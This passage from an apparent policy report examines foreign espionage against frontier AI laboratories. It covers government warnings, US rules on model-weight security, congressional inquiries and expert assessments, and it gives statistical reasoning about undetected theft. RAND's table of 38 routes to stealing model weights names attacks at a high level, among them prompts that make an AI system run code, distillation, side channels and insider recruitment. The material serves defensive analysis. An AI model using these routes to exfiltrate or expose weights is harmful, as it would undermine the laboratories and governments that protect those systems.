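The five services' agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they share much of their intelligence and could share the same mistake. They also had an interest in persuading the audience, since Wray was asking technology companies to work more closely with the FBI, and an agency's budget depends partly on how serious its threats appear. The warning may still be correct, but someone without a security clearance cannot tell how much it rested on secret evidence about AI and how much on two decades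 of theft from makers of turbines, pigments and aircraft parts.

The chiefs released five principles for technology companies, covering knowing the threats and securing a company's working environment, products, partnerships and growth. British officials had developed more detailed guidance with the industry for start-ups and university spin-outs, according to NPSA's *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation*, a page from Britain's protective security agency. All five countries adopted a shared version in October 2024. It offered "cost-effective measures that companies can take from day one", according to ODNI's *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024), a release from the US Director of National Intelligence's office.

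McCallum had said that it would be "a false victory" to make the average start-up as hard a target as MI5. That is sensible for a company with ten employees and one patent. But a frontier laboratory is a much more valuable target, and measures designed to be cheap for a start-up would not keep a leading state's hackers away from the laboratory's weights.

### The NSA's security centre

The National Security Agency had announced its AI Security Center on 28 September 2023, about three weeks before the Stanford meeting. Clark (2023), in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, quoted the NSA's director, General Paul Nakasone, as saying that adversaries had stolen American intellectual property for decades and "will seek to co-opt our advances in AI". He based this forecast on past thefts of other technology and cited no theft of AI. SecurityWeek reported that the centre followed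 an NSA study identifying the protection of AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge.

In April 2024 the centre, with other American and allied agencies, issued guidance on running AI systems securely. It recommended keeping a model's weights in an isolated, tightly restricted store. The advice was sound, but it was mainly for organisations that run models built by someone else. Further guidance was to follow on subjects such as data security and model security, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*.

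By November 2026 the NSA had renamed it the Super Intelligence Security Center. On a web page of the same name, the agency makes a firmer claim than Nakasone did, saying "We know our adversaries are using and testing tools" against American systems. The page names no adversary, target or incident. The claim would be true even if only one foreign group had tried one tool, and it covers attempts to corrupt a model as well as attempts to steal one.

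The centre's stated job is to protect national security systems and defence contractors. It can advise a commercial laboratory that wants its help, but it does not inspect laboratories or set rules for them.

### Two rules on weights that did not last

The strongest federal requirement on the security of model weights was that developers report on it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the largest AI models to tell the Commerce Department who owned and possessed the weights and what physical and digital measures protected them. Developers also had to report how they protected the training process and share the results of safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry.

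The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. About 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their maximum speed, would need a year to do that much work. Few companies could afford to train such a model in 2023.

Biden's order set no minimum security standard, so a company could comply by reporting that its security was poor. Even so, officials could have compared laboratories and seen which had no protection against a dishonest employee. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finished it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The government lost an ongoing source of information about the security of model weights. It had not yet published anything from it that would help outsiders judge whether the laboratories were as exposed as its warnings implied.

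Biden dealt with foreign spying more directly in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which he signed on 24 October 2024. He wrote that foreign states almost certainly aimed to obtain the results of American AI research, and listed the methods that rivals had used to acquire American science, including insiders and hacking. He cited no AI case, although prosecutors had charged Ding seven months earlier.

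NSM-25 placed duties on the government but not on laboratories. Officials had 90 days to review whether intelligence agencies were giving enough attention to foreign threats to American AI, and 180 days to identify the weakest points in the AI supply chain and how foreign actors might attack them. Both deadlines fell after Trump took office, and the results would have been largely classified anyway.

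In its last week the Biden administration also issued the first export control on model weights, as part of a rule on AI chips. The control covered weights from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Officials said that the rule would have burdened companies and offended friendly countries, but did not argue that the weights were safe.

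The export control would not have directly stopped hackers, who would have ignored it. It might have stopped a company from storing weights in a poorly protected foreign data centre. It could also have changed the prosecution of insiders. Someone who knowingly sent controlled weights to China without a licence would have broken export law, and prosecutors would not have needed to prove intent to benefit the Chinese government, the point on which the espionage case against Ding failed.

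### Voluntary help since 2025

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 replaced these rules with offers of help and set no new requirements for laboratories. It recommended that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders. It also recommended a centre where companies could share information about threats to AI, a security standard to protect government data centres from the most capable states, and tests of Chinese models.

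Eleven months later Trump turned part of this into an order. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence leaders 120 days, until October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The help includes threat intelligence, joint test attacks, research on defences, and better security for data centres. *After Mythos*, published in May by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had similarly proposed that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers.

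The most useful item may be help with vetting staff, because a laboratory can check a candidate's employment history but not whether the candidate has appeared in intelligence files, which only the government can do. Laboratories can refuse the help, however, and the least secure companies may have the most reason to keep officials out.

NSPM-11 also cancelled NSM-25. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called NSM-25 "an outdated document" that had burdened the government's use of AI with "ideological mandates", a complaint that has little to do with counterintelligence. Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI that threatens the United States. An agency could do this by studying Chinese models, without looking for spies at American AI laboratories. NSPM-11's classified annex may deal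 with spying more directly.

Trump had signed a separate order on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which made it federal policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". He cited no theft, and little of the order is about preventing one. Its main provision is a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to models with advanced hacking skills for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order requires insider risk to be managed for that government access, but not among the developer's own staff. Trump also told prosecutors to concentrate on people who use AI to break into computers, which is a different crime from breaking into an AI company.

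The same order set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. The clearinghouse resembles the information-sharing centre in the Action Plan, but a laboratory could not use a list of flaws in other companies' software to learn which foreign group was trying to recruit its engineers.

| Measure | Effect on companies that hold model weights | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | A duty to report how they protect the weights of the largest models | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
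| NSM-25, October 2024 | No duty; agencies had to assess foreign threats to American AI | Trump replaced it in June 2026 |
| Export rule, January 2025 | A licence to send some weights abroad | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025, before it applied |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | An offer of help against hackers and insiders | NSPM-11 turned the offer into an order to agencies |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | An option to give the government early access to some models | Agencies had until August 2026 to design the scheme |
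| NSPM-11, June 2026 | An option to join security partnerships | Agencies had until October 2026 to develop them |

No federal measure in force requires a laboratory to meet a security standard or report a theft to the federal government, though some state and European laws go further. Trump's order of 2 June states that its scheme creates no licensing requirement for new models.

Officials have nevertheless acted quickly against foreign users. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours and restored them gradually after talks with the administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. The order would not have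 affected anyone who had already stolen the models' weights, and this is a stronger argument for protecting the weights than those in most of the official warnings.

The October sanctions over Ding's theft were a punishment after the event, and they too placed no duty on American laboratories.

### What Congress has alleged and asked

Congress has published more detailed accusations than the intelligence agencies, mostly about distillation. In April 2025 a report by the House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, shaping answers to suit the Communist Party, using restricted Nvidia chips, and very probably copying American models through unlawful distillation. The last charge was that people had misused access to a model's answers. The Washington Times (2025) summarised it as DeepSeek staff having "infiltrated" American models, which misleadingly suggests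 a break-in. The committee relied partly on a statement from OpenAI, which competes with DeepSeek. China's embassy called the claims "groundless".

On 20 November 2026, the Select Committee published a joint report with the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on American companies' use of Chinese models that anyone can download. The committees obtained documents from, or held briefings with, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. These companies could explain why they chose Chinese models, but they were not victims of theft. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees also drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories.

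The two chairmen wrote that Beijing was using "stolen intelligence", by which they meant distillation, to close the gap with America. Their public sources include the September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA. That advisory was probably based in part on what AI companies had told the agencies. The accusations in a company's blog post, an advisory and a committee report may therefore all rest on the same records. The committees' classified annex may contain independent evidence, but outsiders cannot assess it.

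The committees also reported that a downloadable model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, could build complete hacking tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. Lohn had suggested in April that China might have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do. A Chinese agency that can download a comparable model has less need to risk stealing weights, at least until American laboratories build the next model.

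The main bill on laboratory security, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, would direct the NSA's centre to write a "playbook" on defending advanced AI from theft, which would identify weaknesses in data centres and at developers. Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young sponsored a Senate version that covers stolen weights and insiders, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*. The playbook would add to the government's existing advice, and laboratories could ignore it. It could still be better than any advice a company can buy, because NSA staff know how a state would attack a laboratory from planning such operations themselves.

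On 29 April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote directly to nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The standard letter, included in Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), gives 26 May as the deadline for answers, although Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) gave it as 20 May.

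The senators' letter is one of the few official warnings to cite a public AI case. It pointed to Ding's conviction as an example of spying by the Chinese Communist Party, and said the Justice Department "found" that Chinese national policies had motivated him. The department had alleged this, but in August the judge threw out the counts that depended on a link to the Chinese government. The letter now supports the narrower point that an insider stole a company's AI technology. The senators also relied on an unnamed April 2025 report about pressure on Chinese researchers abroad. Judging by its contents, this was probably a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, not the Select Committee's report on DeepSeek.

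Their questions are better than their evidence. They asked each company how many people have privileged access to its weights, whether it believes it can protect them from Chinese attackers, and whether it would tell the government about a suspected theft. They also asked how many Chinese citizens it employs and how many of them can reach the weights. Those two numbers would not show which employees pose a risk. A count of everyone with access, whatever their nationality, is a better measure of how many people a foreign agency could try to recruit.

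In letters dated 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to model weights. The government's warnings lack this data. Few thefts of weights are publicly known, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French version of the Reuters report that revealed the letters. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy immediately responded to Reuters.

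Khanna warned that China could wipe out the American lead with a single click by stealing an advanced model's weights. This exaggerates what one theft would achieve, since the thief would still have fewer chips and would lack the methods for building the next model. His request for a record of attempted thefts was more justified. Unlike the intelligence agencies, the companies can describe attacks on their own networks without exposing a spy or an intercepted message, though they may worry about lawsuits and alarming investors.

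As a member of the minority party, Khanna cannot force the companies to answer. Even full replies would be hard to compare. OpenAI stopped SweetSpecter's phishing emails before the hackers' aim became clear, so one company might count such an attempt as an attack on its weights and another might not. A company with good monitoring would also probably report more attempts than one with little monitoring.

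## Expert assessments of laboratory security

Companies have published little about attempts to steal their models, so outsiders rely on specialists to judge how well a laboratory could withstand an attack by a state. Most of them base their conclusions on interviews with people who defend or attack networks for a living. These specialists broadly agree that a capable state could break in, but they have much weaker evidence on whether any has done so.

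### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

The most detailed assessment is still RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts (31, according to its conclusion). Six were government security specialists, and 14 held senior jobs at frontier AI companies. The rest were security experts from industry, AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats. Company staff know their own defences best but have a reason to make them sound adequate.

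RAND used the interviews and published sources to list 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories.

| Category | Number of routes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software flaws, including ones the maker does not know about |
| Using existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff, cracking passwords |
| Breaking the access control system | 4 | Defeating its encryption, planting a hidden way in |
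| Going round the main defences | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Prompts that make a system run code, distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, reading signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Hiding a device on the premises, an armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment or software the company buys |
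| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a spy in a job |

Incidents at AI companies have so far involved only a few of these routes. For example, SweetSpecter tried to trick OpenAI's staff, and the hackers who breached Mercor attacked a supplier. RAND warned that strong defences against one category do not make up for weak defences against another.

To keep speculation off the list, RAND's researchers included a route if they found evidence of its use in a real attack, or if several experts reported uses that had never become public. They also accepted a few newer routes, mostly specific to AI, that most of the experts who commented considered likely. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 routes.

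The hackers who breached LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. In Operation Aurora, hackers used targeted phishing to reach trade secrets at Google and other leading American companies. These cases show that these routes work against companies that take security seriously, but not that anyone has used them to take a frontier model's weights.

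The experts also scored how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed by each route. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only basic security, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the intruder closer to the weights. A high score for a state is therefore not a forecast that it could steal OpenAI's weights. But each score covers a single operation, and a state can keep trying. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten of them would give an 89% chance of at least one success.

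### What RAND concluded about states

RAND's researchers defined five levels of security and wrote that "achieving SL5", the highest, "is currently not possible". They did not believe standard products and practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A company would probably need help from national security agencies, and some of the equipment required did not yet exist.

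They did not say the same of SL4, which is meant to stop the more routine operations that leading states can carry out more than 100 times a year. SL4 would still be a large step for a commercial company, because it calls for four independent layers of security and limits on outgoing data built into the hardware.

The experts agreed fairly well about attacks by criminals and amateurs but much less about attacks by states. Some thought the measures RAND listed for SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data, which Anthropic has since adopted. Some called the limits extremely useful, and others said they would badly disrupt legitimate work without stopping thieves.

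RAND's finding on states is therefore an informed judgement, and the experts disagreed about it. It may be too optimistic, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The finding concerns what good security requires, and RAND did not grade any laboratory's defences.

### Assessments since 2024

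In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues reported that the experts they consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by foreign states as the top priority. The ranking makes sense if companies cannot keep the best attackers out, because a government can still threaten consequences.

Confidential computing came fourth. It uses special hardware to protect a model's weights while chips are processing them, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read the weights. RAND's experts had overwhelmingly favoured it in 2024, when it was not yet ready for commercial use. Its high ranking two years later suggests that much of the work was still unfinished.

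The two studies are not fully independent. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav helped write both, and three of the 2026 paper's other authors had advised RAND on the first study. Their agreement shows that a fairly small group of specialists has held the same view for two years.

The laboratories' own statements are hard to compare. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that developers' security commitments vary. RAND created its scale partly so that outsiders could tell what such commitments mean in practice, but they can use it that way only if companies say where they stand on it. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard roughly matches RAND's SL3, apart from ASL-3's exception for insiders with the most access. Anthropic does not claim that the standard would stop a state that targets the company, so it does not contradict the outside experts on the main question.

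### Gladstone AI's report

Jeremie and Edouard Harris made much stronger claims in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). The brothers work at Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI security. Over a year, they interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, former state hackers, and researchers and executives from leading laboratories. *When the world's at stake* (2025), a War on the Rocks article calling for tighter security, credited them with "extraordinary inside access".

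A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws in the company's systems. One could give a user access to the weights of OpenAI's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights off the company's servers without detection. He said that both flaws remained unfixed for months after staff reported them, and that he did not know whether OpenAI had fixed them since.

OpenAI told TIME magazine that it was not clear what the claims referred to but that they "appear outdated" (Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). The company said it had a rigorous security programme overseen by a committee of its board. In this reply, OpenAI did not deny that the flaws once existed. Its statement and the researcher's account could both be true if OpenAI fixed the flaws after he left.

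The brothers' most concrete evidence is about sabotage. In November 2024 they toured an AI data centre with former special forces soldiers, one of whom thought he could destroy a key component for under $20,000. The centre's own head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. The details are secret, but asking people with relevant experience to assess a particular site is a sounder method than asking people what they have heard. The evidence shows that someone could disable a data centre, which is different from copying a model.

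Harris and Harris also examined whether spies could recover a model's weights from the signals that computers give off, such as small changes in power use. Other researchers have argued that these signals carry too little data to reveal the weights. Harris and Harris considered it plausible that some states could extract weights this way under certain conditions. They had watched a demonstration that used power consumption to work out the architecture of a small model, which is much less information than the weights of a large one. RAND's experts had disagreed sharply about attacks of this kind.

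Harris and Harris wrote that all the frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or other access inside them. They also reported that laboratory insiders had told them, during an earlier investigation that ended in early 2024, that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

### What a reader cannot check

Harris and Harris did not name the insiders who described these thefts or identify a laboratory, a model, a date or a thief, so readers cannot tell whether several people saw evidence of different thefts or had all heard the same rumour. The claim that every laboratory is penetrated closely matches the opinion of one unnamed former defence official. The published version is redacted, and Harris and Harris say they randomised the length of the blacked-out passages, so readers cannot tell how much text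 is missing. The unredacted version, which they say circulated in the White House, may contain better evidence.

Two of their accounts are a little more specific, though neither mentions model weights. The brothers told TIME they had learned of an attack on a top American technology company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property, but they did not identify the company or describe what was stolen. A former senior intelligence official also told them of secret cases in which China had obtained unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students. If this is true, many people could have seen the research, and it is a little surprising that none of them has described it publicly.

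Harris and Harris said that later reports of Chinese spying had shown that the insiders' concerns were justified, but the public cases they cited do not establish this. Their examples include the failed phishing emails to OpenAI and Ding's theft. They wrote that Ding had passed secrets to Chinese companies, but prosecutors never showed that he had. A better example is the theft by Chinese state-backed hackers of a Microsoft key that opened encrypted data on cloud servers. The breach shows how a state might reach a laboratory's weights through the laboratory's cloud provider.

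The brothers also wrote that "we should assume" the Chinese government knows all the algorithmic secrets of American laboratories and has given them to leading Chinese companies. A security team may sensibly plan on that assumption, but it is much weaker as a description of events. The brothers admit in a footnote that they had no specific information about which companies had received the secrets. In another footnote, they credit DeepSeek with three techniques that together made its training more than ten times as efficient. A company capable of this may have made its progress without stolen methods.

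Gladstone's earlier evidence was sometimes even more indirect. The Washington Times (2024) reported an anecdote from Edouard Harris about a laboratory security official who seemed unaware of the danger of Chinese technology theft. The official had spoken to an AI worker, an insider relayed the conversation to Gladstone, and Harris described it to the newspaper. The story could have become more striking with each retelling.

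Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave the brothers some support. He told TIME that criminal gangs had already hacked their way to Nvidia's intellectual property, and that Chinese intelligence services are far more capable. This is a good argument that laboratories are vulnerable, but it does not confirm that every one of them has been penetrated.

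### No confirmed theft by December 2025

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, states that as of December 2025 there was no confirmed and publicly documented case of anyone stealing a model's weights. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and China and allies of the United States were among the governments that nominated members of its advisory panel. Industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so the companies most likely to know of a public case could have pointed it out, though they would have had less reason to disclose a secret one.

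The statement does not rule out thefts that victims have kept quiet, thefts they never noticed, or thefts of training methods. It also appears to conflict with the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models that RAND cited, though Bengio and colleagues may have regarded Meta's as a leak by someone with permission to hold the file.

The insiders' claim of regular theft could be true, but it is not an established fact. Nobody has publicly confirmed any such thefts, and the claim comes from unnamed people quoted in a redacted report.

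### Former employees as witnesses

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching the early stages of model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that both companies were racing recklessly towards AI able to improve itself. In October he said on a podcast that China already had spies at both companies. Asked how sure he was, he answered "90% sure", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

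Coxon gave little support for his view. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026) reports him saying that people inside the companies talked about spies, sometimes as a joke. He named no suspects, said he did not want a witch hunt, and acknowledged that he was not a specialist in security procedures.

A researcher had told Harris and Harris about a similar joke that his American employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies were probably taking everything. The two accounts show that staff have suspected espionage at more than one time, but they are poor evidence that it happened, because people can share a joke without any of them having witnessed espionage.

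Coxon's 90% is best read as a measure of his own confidence. Someone could reach a similar figure without entering a laboratory, by reasoning that Chinese intelligence would try hard to recruit at such companies and that one success among thousands of employees would be enough. Whether a few public cases can support such an estimate is a separate statistical question. Even if Coxon is right, a spy in one department might have no access to the model weights.

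Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy and cyber security, called Coxon's claim irresponsible, according to the Romanian report *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* (Antena 3). The Taiwanese report *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* (聯合新聞網) noted that Coxon had presented no evidence. Triolo's objection is fair, because giving such a high figure in public on so little evidence will bring suspicion on Chinese colleagues who cannot disprove an accusation that names nobody. His short comment does not, however, show that Coxon is wrong.

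Press coverage may have made this worse. Antena 3 wrote that almost 40% of the laboratories' employees are Chinese, but the figure it cited is for top AI researchers throughout the United States. NDTV presented Coxon as open to hiring restrictions like those in the aerospace industry. Infobae reported that he called for stronger vetting without specifying how, and that he said a ban on Chinese citizens would probably come, which he found sad because they were his friends.

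Coxon's complaint that the companies did not check their employees' backgrounds was more credible, because an employee knows what checks he went through himself and a company can answer by describing its procedures. The former OpenAI researcher who reported two flaws to Harris and Harris was likewise describing systems he had worked with. Former staff are much more useful as witnesses to the rules and weaknesses they saw than as judges of which colleagues secretly work for a foreign government.

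Company leaders can learn from their security teams about intrusions that a researcher would never hear of. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that he assumed foreign spies had already obtained sensitive information from American AI companies, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*. He thought they mainly wanted algorithmic secrets, some only a few lines long. Admitting probable theft reflects badly on his company, but he too was stating an assumption, and he was asking the government for help.

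People also draw opposite conclusions from the same suspicion. Harris and Harris wanted much better security so that America could keep its lead. Coxon argued that the lead is worth little because China can steal whatever the laboratories build, and that slowing American research would therefore slow China too. His argument holds only if the thefts are both easy and extensive, and his evidence does not show that they are.

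### When a weakness is reason enough to act

An inspection or a test attack can show that a laboratory is vulnerable, but showing that a theft occurred requires a trace of it, such as a log of the transfer, a copy in the wrong hands or a thief's confession. Harris and Harris came close to treating vulnerability alone as evidence of theft when they argued that China was probably aware of the two OpenAI flaws because news of them had reached Gladstone.

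A laboratory should not wait for a confirmed theft before improving its security. It cannot recall stolen weights, and RAND noted that the most persistent intruders usually go undiscovered for years. One expert told Harris and Harris that reaching SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years, so a company that started work only after discovering a theft would remain exposed for much of the next model's useful life.

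How much a laboratory should spend on security depends on how much harm a theft would do. Suppose a measure costs $50 million a year and lowers the annual chance of theft from 5% to 3%. It pays for itself only if a theft would cause more than $2.5 billion of damage. If the only loss were the nearly $200 million that Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train, the measure would save an average of only about $4 million a year. The case for expensive protection therefore rests mostly on the loss of a commercial lead or on harm to the public, and companies have little reason to pay to prevent public harm.

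The Washington think tank IFP (2025) called inadequate security at AI laboratories a market failure and proposed that the government create special zones for secure data centres. The argument holds even without a confirmed theft, as long as the danger is serious and companies would not address it themselves.

The argument for security does not justify every measure. RAND pointed out that hackers have breached American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, so knowing that a top state could get into a laboratory is not enough to determine how much protection is worth buying. If the most pessimistic of RAND's experts are right, a company could spend a great deal on the highest level of security and still lose its model weights.

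A company can require a second person's approval for access to its model weights without suspecting anyone in particular. But firing an engineer for spying, or punishing a Chinese company for using stolen secrets, requires evidence that a theft occurred, not just that it would have been easy.

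## Estimating undetected espionage from a few public cases

Many advocates of tighter security treat the public cases as a small sample of a much larger number. Aschenbrenner took this view of the Ding case, and The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018) described recent indictments and arrests as "only two of hundreds, if not thousands of cases".

The Diplomat's article drew on 274 documented cases of Chinese espionage around the world, which is enough to support a claim of "hundreds" of cases. A claim of "thousands" requires an assumption about how many cases were never documented. If the total were 2,000, only about one in seven would have been documented. That may be true, but a list of known cases cannot show how many are missing.

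### From a theft to a public case

A theft can become a public case only if someone notices it. Google found Ding's main uploads only because he had promoted his start-up in public. A more careful thief would have avoided that publicity, so public cases probably make spies look clumsier than they are. Intrusions by a state's best hackers are the least likely to become public.

Even when a victim discovers a theft, it may not report it. The IP Commission (2017), a private group led by a former Director of National Intelligence and a former ambassador to China, noted that companies may not know about a theft and have little incentive to report one they discover. OpenAI told neither the public nor the FBI about the 2023 breach of its forum.

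Prosecutors also decide which cases to bring. They need evidence they can show in court and, usually, a suspect they can arrest. If officials learn of a theft through a spy or an intercepted message, they may keep it secret to protect the source. This hides state operations more than thefts by ordinary employees.

All these filters reduce the number of public cases, but investigators' priorities can also inflate the Chinese share of them. Suppose engineers steal secrets 100 times for Chinese companies and 100 times for American ones. If investigators look harder for the Chinese cases and catch 20% of them but only 10% of the American ones, the public sees 20 Chinese cases and 10 American ones. Two thirds of the public cases then involve theft for Chinese companies, although the true share is half.

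The public record could therefore undercount Chinese intelligence operations and overrepresent engineers who took files to Chinese employers.

### How much depends on the share that becomes public

The figures here are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real rates. If *q* is the share of thefts that become public and *k* is the number of public cases, the total number of thefts is roughly *k* divided by *q*.

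| Share that becomes public (*q*) | Estimated total if one case is public | Chance that ten thefts leave no public trace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10 | 35% |
| 1% | 100 | 90% |

One public case can represent two thefts or a hundred, because small disagreements about each filter multiply. If companies notice half of all thefts and report 40% of those, and prosecutors charge half of the reported thefts, 10% become public. Halving all three guesses lowers the share to 1.25% and raises the estimated total for each public case from 10 thefts to 80.

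Even if *q* were known to be exactly 10%, one public case would be a poor guide to the number of thefts. A single theft would produce a public case 10% of the time, and 45 thefts would produce no more than one about 5% of the time.

The formula also assumes that every theft is equally likely to come to light. Suppose employees carry out 100 thefts, of which 10% become public, and intelligence agencies carry out 20, of which 1% do. About ten employee cases would become public, and probably no agency cases. Someone who studied only those ten could conclude that states were not involved, or could add a large number of state thefts to the estimate without any evidence from those cases.

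The same reasoning applies to model weights, for which no theft has been publicly confirmed. If *q* is 10%, the chance that no theft becomes public is 35% after ten thefts and 4% after thirty. The absence of a public case is therefore some evidence against frequent theft, but very little against one or two thefts.

Suppose someone initially thinks a theft of model weights is as likely to have happened as not, and that one in ten such thefts becomes public. In 100 imaginary worlds, 50 contain a theft, and five of those thefts become public. Seeing no public case rules out those five worlds, leaving 45 with a theft and 50 without, so the probability of a theft falls only from 50% to about 47%. The absence of a public case is therefore little reason to stop worrying about theft, but it is no reason to worry more.

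Coxon's 90% confidence that China has spies at OpenAI and Anthropic depends on a similar unstated assumption about how likely each employee is to be a spy. If each of a company's 5,000 employees independently had a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy would be 92%. If each had a 1 in 20,000 chance, it would be 22%. Public cases are not enough to determine which rate is closer to the truth.

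### The CSIS list of Chinese espionage

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) compiled one of the best-known lists of cases, which contains 224 reported incidents of Chinese espionage against the United States from 2000 to February 2023. An earlier edition, *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), had 152.

Where the researchers could identify the actor and the aim, 49% of the incidents on the longer list directly involved employees of the Chinese military or government, and 54% were attempts to get commercial technology. Hacking accounted for 46%. These figures are good evidence that the Chinese state spies on American companies. But they come from public reports, so they cover only espionage that people discovered and chose to publicise. CSIS called the list "more anecdotal than we would like" and acknowledged that a rise in incidents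 after 2009 could reflect more reporting as well as more spying.

The total of 224 is also inexact. Entries for April 2005 and April 2006 describe the same theft of Space Shuttle data in identical words. Other entries concern a spy balloon, stolen pandemic relief money, and two Chinese nationals accused of laundering cryptocurrency for North Korean hackers. CSIS left out more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese ones of intellectual property theft, so a broader definition could have produced a much longer list.

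Some entries present accusations as fact. The first states that three men formed a joint venture to steal trade secrets from Lucent, an American telecoms company. *Red Scare?* (Fang and Li, 2021) reports that one of them jumped bail in 2004 and that prosecutors dropped the charges against the other two a year later. The list also states that Jizhong Chen stole Apple's secrets for a Chinese competitor, although he had pleaded not guilty.

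None of the 224 entries concerns the theft of an AI model's weights. The list ends before Ding's arrest and most of the events people now cite about AI laboratories, so it can help show that China has the motive and the means, but it cannot be used to estimate the rate of theft from these companies.

### The China Initiative's results

The Justice Department's China Initiative ran from November 2018 to February 2022. AAJA Voices' *It won't take long until it's my turn* cited an MIT Technology Review analysis that found at least 150 defendants in 77 cases. This might be a better count because prosecutors had to take their evidence to court, but it probably missed some cases that the department did not publicise, since the reporters relied partly on its announcements.

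Many defendants were not accused of stealing anything. MIT Technology Review reported that prosecutors had also charged people with grant fraud and lying on visa applications, and that since 2019 the China Initiative had largely targeted academics. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) found that the guilty verdicts ranged from clear economic espionage to what seemed minor administrative offences.

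A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying to the FBI about his ties to China and failing to report income from a Chinese university. CSIS nevertheless named him in an entry about attempted theft of biological research.

Anming Hu, of the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, was the first academic to go on trial under the US Department of Justice's China Initiative. The jury deadlocked, and a judge later acquitted him. The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* reports that the judge criticised the prosecution, which relied on false evidence.

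However, Elizabeth Rowe, a law professor who studied the professors' prosecutions, found that courts had convicted almost all of them of some crime, but that prosecutors had charged none of them with economic espionage. Neither Lieber's conviction nor Hu's acquittal belongs in a count of stolen trade secrets. The programme's 77 cases are therefore the wrong number to multiply when estimating undetected theft.

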